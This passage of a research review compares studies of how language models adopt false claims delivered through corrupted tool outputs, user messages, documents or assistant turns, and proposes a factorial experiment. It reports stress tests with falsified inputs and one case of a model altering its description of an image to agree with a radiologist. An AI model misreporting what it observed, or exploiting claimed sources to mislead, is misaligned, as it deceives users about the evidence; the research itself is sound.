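Yang and colleagues also tested three instructions on six of the models: compare results with what you already know, verify conflicting results with another tool call, and disclose conflicts to the user. With no added instruction, these models adopted 75.4% of the plausible errors from search, 39.0% from the sub-agent and 40.2% from the code executor. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy when the tool was right, followed by the change in adoption of plausible errors. For search, the changes in adoption cover only questions on which the model received the false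 answer both with and without the instruction.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3, −5.3 | −4.5, −9.8 | +0.2, −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1, −4.0 | +1.8, −4.0 | +0.1, −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9, −2.9 | −1.8, −1.0 | +0.1, −1.6 |

Comparing worked best for search and the sub-agent, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. In search, almost all of the drop came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. No other model lost a full percentage point.

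Verifying had almost no downside, and it might work better in practice than it did in this experiment. A second search usually returned the same false answer because the experiment corrupted its results too. On the real web, an independent source would often be right.

Labels had less effect. The researchers marked every search result with a source or a reliability rating and told the models to take it into account. "Low" reliability reduced adoption by 4.0 points on matched questions, and "high" made no clear difference. Average adoption rates for results labelled Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit and X were all between 71.1% and 72.4%. Models strongly prefer newspapers to social media accounts when the two disagree, but here every result had the same label and none gave the right answer, so the models' only alternative to a dubious source was their own memory. Without the instruction to consider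 the labels, none of them had a clear effect.

The researchers also examined the internal activations of three models using the code executor. Among runs where the model accepted the returned number, a linear probe could separate corrupted from correct results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The probe may have detected differences in the numbers' form rather than any recognition of the error by the model, since multiplying an output can, for instance, add decimal places.

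Steering the activations towards the "corrupted" side at a low strength helped Qwen3-30B a little. Its adoption fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with corrupted results rose from 23% to 29%. But with the same steering, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 17% to 7% while its adoption fell only from 28% to 25%, so it repeated slightly fewer of the tool's errors but made more errors of other kinds. At the highest strength, Qwen3-30B got only 10% of the problems right even when the executor worked properly.

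### Calibrating trust in the model's own code

Xu and colleagues tried to fix the opposite error. Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the model's confidence while writing the code to decide whether it should believe the result. For a program of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max_v \, p_i(v)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gave to token $v$ at position $i$. If $C$ is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that it has great confidence in the code and should believe the result. Otherwise it inserts one saying that the model has no confidence in the code and should consider improving it or changing its reasoning.

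Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points for each of eight models, without any training. Ignoring correct tool results also accounted for a smaller share of the models' errors. In efficiency tests on four of the models, the method used 5% to 11% fewer tokens. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well, but a very low one, which made the model trust every result, reduced accuracy. The gain therefore doesn't come just from telling the model to believe its tools.

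Because the method averages over tokens, the same doubt counts for less in a longer program. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to every token except one, where its best option has a probability of 0.1. In a 50-token program, $C = 0.1^{1/50} \approx 0.955$, and the method prompts the model to think again, but in a 100-token program $C$ rises to 0.977, and the method prompts it to trust the result.

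A more basic limit is that $C$ measures confidence in the code, not whether the executor works. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, any of the models could write the line of code for a multiplication with near certainty, so the method would probably have the model believe the corrupted number.

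## The same claim moved between user, tool and document

Models repeat false claims from both users and tools, but most of the rates come from separate experiments with different questions and false claims, so they can't show which channel models believe more. A few studies have delivered the same or nearly the same claim through more than one channel, and their results conflict. Models sometimes believe the tool far more than the user, sometimes the reverse, and sometimes both about equally.

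### When the user passes on a tool's output

Yang and colleagues took the corrupted outputs from their tool experiments and gave them to six of their models in two other ways. In the user version, the user introduced the search results with "Here's what I found online:" and the sub-agent's summaries with "I had someone look into these; here's what they reported:". For arithmetic, the user just stated the number. In the context version, the same material came under the header "Context:", which is a common way to give a model retrieved documents. The table shows how often the models adopted plausible errors, with override rates in brackets:

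| Material | From the tool | From the user | Under a context header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% (66.7%) | 77.4% (71.1%) | 82.7% (78.9%) |
| Sub-agent's summaries | 39.0% (26.0%) | 36.7% (25.6%) | 37.4% (27.1%) |
| Code executor's number | 40.2% (39.4%) | 1.8% (0.2%) | 3.8% (1.5%) |

The channel made no clear difference for the summaries. On average, search results were about as persuasive from the user as from the tool, and somewhat more persuasive under the context header, though three of the six models accounted for nearly all of that increase. Individual models shifted in opposite directions when the search results came from the user instead of the tool, with Gemma-4-31B adopting 17.3 points more of the errors and GPT-OSS-20B 7.2 points fewer.

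In arithmetic, by contrast, GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the code executor's errors and none of the user's. But more than the channel changed. In the tool version, the model had a code executor and instructions to use it. In the other versions it had no tool, so it had to either accept the number or do the calculation itself. The results therefore don't by themselves show that models are more likely to accept arithmetic claims from tools than from users.

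The models probably did the calculation. When the user's number was correct, their accuracy was 3.2 points below the 99.8% they reached with a working executor. On their own, the six models got about 86% right, so they can't just have been ignoring the user. They seem to have used the number when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

The stated source also changed in arithmetic, where a user who states a number is personally vouching for it, but it hardly changed for the other two tools. When a user pastes in search results, the page titles are still there, and the user is only passing on what the web pages claim.

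The search comparison has smaller flaws. In the tool version, the models wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly, while the other versions gave them one fixed set of five results without web addresses. Yang and colleagues note that tool access and the structure of the interaction varied along with the presentation.

### A radiologist's finding against a tool's

In a small pilot with medical images, a false finding was less persuasive when it came from a tool than when it came from a user message. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a false finding. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or from a user message that quoted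 it and credited it to a radiologist.

The table shows how often each model gave up an answer it had got right without a tool:

| Model | Cases it had right | Gave up after the tool's finding | Gave up after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

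Opus 5, the strongest of the four, gave up 10 of its 13 correct answers when the claim came from the radiologist and one when it came from the tool. The two versions gave different results in nine cases, and the radiologist was more persuasive in all of them. If each of those cases had been a coin flip, a split this lopsided would have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^9 \approx 0.004$. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure even in such a small sample (the plan was to run 251 cases), but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 69-point gap starts at 23 points, and under two other wordings of the radiologist's sentence, the share of correct answers Opus 5 gave up fell to as low as 53.8%.

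Roy and colleagues are cautious about what caused the gap because the two versions differed in many ways. The tool's finding was structured data with two fields, labeled with the tool's name and requested by the model, while the radiologist's was prose that nobody had requested. The model also had different tools available in each version, and in the tool version it wrote an extra turn before answering.

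Another problem is that the model saw the tool's claim only if it called the tool, whereas the radiologist's claim was always in the prompt. Sonnet 5 called the tool in 8 of its 15 cases and gave up a correct answer in three of those. The other seven cases counted as successful resistance, although Sonnet 5 never saw the claim in them. Counting only the eight cases where it did, its rate of giving up correct answers rises from 20.0% to 37.5%. Opus 5's rate stays at 7.7%.

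However, Opus 5 seems to have mostly ignored the tool, so it may not have been good at spotting false findings. It gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 4 of 20 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 also had the lowest accuracy of the four models without a tool, at 72.2%, so better vision doesn't explain why its answers rarely changed.

With accuracy that low, deferring to a radiologist may even be the right policy. Suppose the radiologist is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the model. When the two disagree, the odds that the model is right are

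$$\frac{0.72}{0.28} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.29,$$

or a probability of about 22%. A model that knew these figures should switch. What is harder to defend is how the models explained themselves. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normal dome shape in both halves of the diaphragm. After the radiologist's claim, it reported that the dome shape was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". It could have deferred to the expert without changing its account of what was in the image.

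### Advice on which function to call

In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) measured what models do after a misleading claim, rather than what they say. They gave 11 models tasks that required several function calls, such as managing files. The misleading claim pointed to the wrong function, and the researchers counted how often the model called that function during the same turn.

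Models complied with 36.3% of confident assertions from users, 27.7% of hedged ones and 27.8% of notes in a tool's output. So confident users appear more persuasive than tools, and this held for 9 of the 11 models. The other two, Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the tool's notes more often.

These three figures don't come from matched sets. The users' assertions covered both functions that only read information and functions that change something, while the tool's notes covered only the second kind. A careful model should be more reluctant to delete a file than to list one, so the tool's notes were tested on harder cases. The wording differed too. A user's assertion described an operation that would supposedly achieve the goal, without naming the function. The tool's note was a system policy that contradicted what the user wanted, which makes it closer to an order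 than a claim.

The notes also had the delivery problem, since a note appeared only if the model called the right function at the right moment. The published rates match rates calculated over all 197 cases, so they seem to count undelivered notes as ones the model resisted, which would make the tool look less persuasive than it was.

The comparison between confident users and users who hedge is much cleaner, because the channel and the type of task stay the same. Tone alone made a difference of 8.6 points, as large as the apparent difference between confident users and tools.

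### Users against documents

The largest comparison, *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers users and documents but not tools. It tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school math. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim from the user, a claim from a document, or both, and each claim could be true or false. Everything was in a single user message, in matched wording, so the experiment tests the effect of the stated source rather than the role label.

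To measure each source's influence, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to whether the model answered correctly. If $\delta_U$ is the effect of a false claim from the user and $\beta_U$ is the extra effect when the claim is true, and $\delta_D$ and $\beta_D$ are the same for a document, then their ratio of user influence to document influence is

$$\frac{U}{D} = e^{(\delta_U + \beta_U) - (\delta_D + \beta_D)}.$$

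A value below 1 means that the document has more influence. The value was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, and the mean was 0.895, so the preference for the document is common but modest. Values ranged from 0.43 for one Qwen3 model to 1.55 for Llama-3.1-70B before chat training.

Because the formula adds the two effects for each source, it measures only how much a *true* claim helps. A separate measure covers false claims and shows the same pattern. For example, models kept 41% of their correct answers when a user contradicted them and 31% when a document did.

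Post-training shifted both model families towards documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19, which favors the user, to 0.85 for the Llama models, and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3. Qwen3 also favored documents more with reasoning on (0.80) than with it off (0.89). Shuowei Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, which is plausible but untested.

The models' preference between user and document almost vanished when the claims were written more naturally. The simple claims were a fixed sentence with the answer filled in, while GPT-4o wrote the more natural ones to fit the details of each question. The average ratio rose from 0.85 with the simple claims to 0.97 with the natural ones on the common-sense questions, and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the math problems.

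### Training a model to resist false claims

Most of the 27 models readily accepted true corrections but also gave up correct answers to false claims. Shuowei Li and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning two small models on a mix of questions with no claims, true claims, false claims and conflicting claims. The table gives accuracy before and after:

| Model | No claim | True claim | False claim | Conflicting claims |
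|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.1% → 63.5% | 93.6% → 85.8% | 16.1% → 44.3% | 59.6% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1% → 74.6% | 96.7% → 89.6% | 10.7% → 51.7% | 59.9% → 73.7% |

Part of the gain came from practice on the questions, because ordinary fine-tuning without any claims raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on false claims from 10.7% to 21.4%. The mixed training added another 30 percentage points, and the models' scores on two unrelated benchmarks barely changed.

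The mixed training also made the models worse at accepting true corrections. When Qwen3-8B was wrong on its own, it adopted a true correction 92% of the time before the training and 65% of the time afterwards. The training raises Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 40.9 points when the outside claim is false and lowers it by 7.2 points when the claim is true, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of the claims are false. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold is about 22%. The training might well help a model that reads random web pages, but it would hurt one that reads a reliable encyclopedia.

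An instruction may achieve some of the same effect more easily. With reasoning on, telling Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge raised the share of correct answers it kept from 45.3% to 56.5%, without making it less likely to accept true corrections.

### An older study that found the reverse

*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Each model received a question and two paragraphs that disagreed about the answer, one supposedly from a database and the other from the user. The researchers then swapped the sources, so that the false paragraph was attributed once to the database and once to the user.

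They report that the order of the two sources isn't an important factor. Averaging their published error rates over the six models suggests that it matters quite a lot:

| Order in the prompt | Wrong when the database is false | Wrong when the user is false | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database first | 7.2% | 21.5% | 14.3 points |
| User first | 9.9% | 17.9% | 8.1 points |

The user was still more persuasive in both orders, but the gap shrank by more than 40% when the user's text came first. For Vicuna, it fell from 23.1 points to 1.5. In every row the models answered correctly most of the time, so they didn't follow the user blindly.

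The age of the models can't fully explain the disagreement, even though chat training seems to have pushed newer ones towards documents. The two studies also disagree about Llama-3-8B, which both tested. When Yuxuan Li and colleagues repeated their test on it, it made errors 21.5% of the time when the user was wrong and 6.1% when the database was. In the larger study, the chat-trained version gave slightly more weight to the user on common-sense questions (a ratio of 1.09) and considerably more to the document on math (0.65).

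A better explanation is that "user" means different things in the two studies. In the larger study the user makes a claim, while in the older one the user supplies a whole paragraph, introduced with "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions". Both sources in the older study are therefore documents, and some of the extra influence may come from the model following the instruction to read the user's.

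### The same paragraph from the assistant

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) moved a false paragraph between the user's message and the assistant's. They tested two OpenAI models and four small open ones on questions that each model could answer correctly. In every version, the last message came from the user and included the question "What is the correct answer?", so the model started a new reply.

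Five of the six models gave up more correct answers when the paragraph came from the user than when it came from the assistant. Only Qwen2.5-7B did the reverse. This adds to the doubts about whether the self-correction blind spot shows trust in the assistant's message. When the user asks a direct question, most of these models are less likely to believe a false paragraph in a finished assistant message than in a user message. But Han and colleagues wrote no paragraphs in the models' own voices, so their result doesn't cover the effect of authorship.

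The preference for the user appears to come from chat training. The base versions of all four open models, which lack that training, were each most easily misled by the assistant's paragraph. After training, three of the four were most easily misled by the user's. The base models have no chat template, so the researchers had to make up role labels, and the two versions therefore differ in their labels as well as their training.

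Text length mattered here too. As the false text grew from one paragraph to three, the gap between user and assistant narrowed in most models and reversed in some. GPT-4o and Mistral-7B were exceptions.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows what else changed when each study changed the channel or the source:

| Comparison | Stated source changed? | Format changed? | Model requested only one? | More persuasive |
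|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, search and summaries | Hardly | Slightly | Yes | Neither, on average |
| Yang and colleagues, arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tool |
| Roy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Radiologist in a user message |
| Waqas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Confident user |
| Shuowei Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Document, usually |
| Yuxuan Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | User |
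| Han and colleagues | No | No | No | User over assistant, usually |

The first row is the most informative. Moving search results from a tool result to a user message changed both the role label and whether the model had asked for them, yet adoption barely changed. Unless the two effects cancelled out, neither seems to matter much for search results. The large gaps appear only in rows where the stated source also changed.

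Newer work supports the idea that much of the effect comes from the stated source. Shapira and colleagues gave models an answer either through a lookup tool that the model called or through a user who said the tool had returned it. The user's report moved most models nearly as much as the real tool result. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) kept a number fixed and credited it to a tool or to the user. All nine models in its arithmetic test adopted more wrong numbers when they were credited to the tool. Whether the tool was a calculator or Python made little difference. The user's wording mattered much more, and a user who described a computation was more persuasive than one who only asserted the result. Anyone who can write the user's message can therefore gain much of a tool's influence by claiming that the answer came from the tool.

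The stated source of a claim doesn't always matter, though. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models the same wrong draft answer and attributed it to a teammate, to an unverified tool, or to no one. GPT-4o mini gave up 26.6%, 25.0% and 28.1% of its correct answers respectively, differences of only one or two answers out of 64. Two other models showed similarly small differences. This is probably partly because neither label suggested much authority, as "professor" or "calculator" would have.

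In most of these results, models seem to rely on who is speaking when there is little else to judge a claim by, and on the text when there is plenty of it. The gaps between roles were large for a lone number or a single sentence about an image, and small for search results, summaries and complete drafts. Within single studies, the gap between user and document nearly closed when the claims fitted the question better, and the gap between user and assistant usually narrowed as the text grew longer. The main exception is the older study by Yuxuan Li and colleagues, where whole paragraphs produced a clear gap, although order and an instruction to read the user's text account for some of it.

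The task also matters, because it determines whether the model can check the claim. A model can redo a multiplication but can't recall a paper it never saw. But being able to check a claim doesn't predict the outcome by itself, since Opus 5 could look at the image again and still followed the radiologist.

Some evidence from model activations also suggests that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are separate behaviors. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) identified an activation direction associated with the stated source and removed it in four model families. Wrong answers that followed the source fell by 22.5 to 31.2 points when the source appeared in a retrieved document and by 20.3 to 26.0 points when it appeared in a system message. Removing the directions for the user or the assistant had smaller effects. The source direction therefore affects answers in both channels,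 as one would expect if models partly separate who made a claim from how it arrived.

### A factorial design

Roy and colleagues name the two conditions their pilot lacked: a tool's finding passed on in a user message, and a radiologist's finding retrieved through a tool. The rates for Opus 5 would fill two cells of a table, and invented figures for the other two show what could be learned:

| | In a user message | In a tool result |
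|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's finding | 77% | 70% (invented) |
| Image tool's finding | 15% (invented) | 8% |

With these invented figures, the stated source would account for 62 of the 69 points and the channel for 7. If the figures were reversed, the channel would account for nearly all of the difference. The published results are compatible with either split.

Even the complete table would leave format and request mixed up with the channel. A factorial experiment varies every suspected cause independently and tests all the combinations. Take a false claim that a bridge closed in 2019. The experimenter can deliver it in a user message or a tool result, with or without the city's transport office as its source, as a sentence or as a data record, and with or without a request from the model. That makes $2^4 = 16$ versions of each claim. Each cause then has its own comparison:

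| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| User message or tool result | Source, wording, request | Role label |
| No source or the transport office | Role, format, request | Stated source |
| Sentence or data record | Role, source, request | Format |
| Model asks for the date, or doesn't | Role, source, wording | Request |

The unusual combinations are all possible. The user can supply the bridge's closing date when the model asks for it. A tool can return the date unrequested, as an extra field in the result, when the model looks up something else about the bridge.

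Sixteen versions may sound expensive, but every answer counts towards all four comparisons. If each version runs on 300 questions and models adopt about 40% of the claims, a comparison of just two versions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{300}} = 0.04,$$

so its 95% interval is about 8 points either way. Averaging over the other three causes puts eight versions on each side, or 2,400 answers, and narrows the interval to about 3 points. (This treats the answers as independent, which is only roughly true when the same questions recur.) The design can also detect combinations that matter more than their parts. For instance, naming the transport office might help a user a lot and a tool hardly at all, because models already assume that the tool has a good source.

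To test documents separately, the experimenter would put the claim in the user's message under a context header and compare it with the same words, from the same stated source, in the user's own sentence. The role label is the same in both, so any difference would come from presenting the claim as a document.

The assistant's message can't be tested in every condition used for the other channels, because a model doesn't request its own statements. It needs two versions, one in which the experimenter writes the false claim into a finished assistant message and one in which the model made the claim itself. For the second, the experimenter can ask each question many times, keep a wrong answer that the model gives only occasionally, and use that answer as the false claim in every channel. The difference between the two assistant versions measures the effect of authorship. The difference between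 the experimenter's assistant version and an unrequested, unsourced sentence from the user measures the effect of role. Every version should end with the same neutral question from the user, so that the model always starts a new reply.

The flaws in the existing studies suggest several precautions. Every version should offer the same tools, and no instruction should tell the model to use a particular tool or read a particular text. To make sure requested claims arrive, the experimenter can run each conversation until the model makes its request, save it, and continue from copies with different replies. Questions where the model never makes a request would then drop out of every version. The experimenter should also test true claims in the same 16 versions, using questions the model gets wrong.

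No published study seems to test all combinations of these causes. *BeliefScope* (2026) takes a similar approach by separating new evidence from pressure by an interested party on the same proposition, but this differs from separating user, tool and document. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* and the studies by Shapira and colleagues are closer in content because they separate the source from the channel, using short answers, where the source should matter most.

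The design should therefore also vary how much text supports the claim. If models rely on the speaker when a claim has no supporting text, the effects of role and stated source should be large for the single sentence about the bridge and smaller when the same claim comes in a full paragraph about its closure. If the effects stay the same size, the pattern across the existing studies probably results from the tasks they happened to use.
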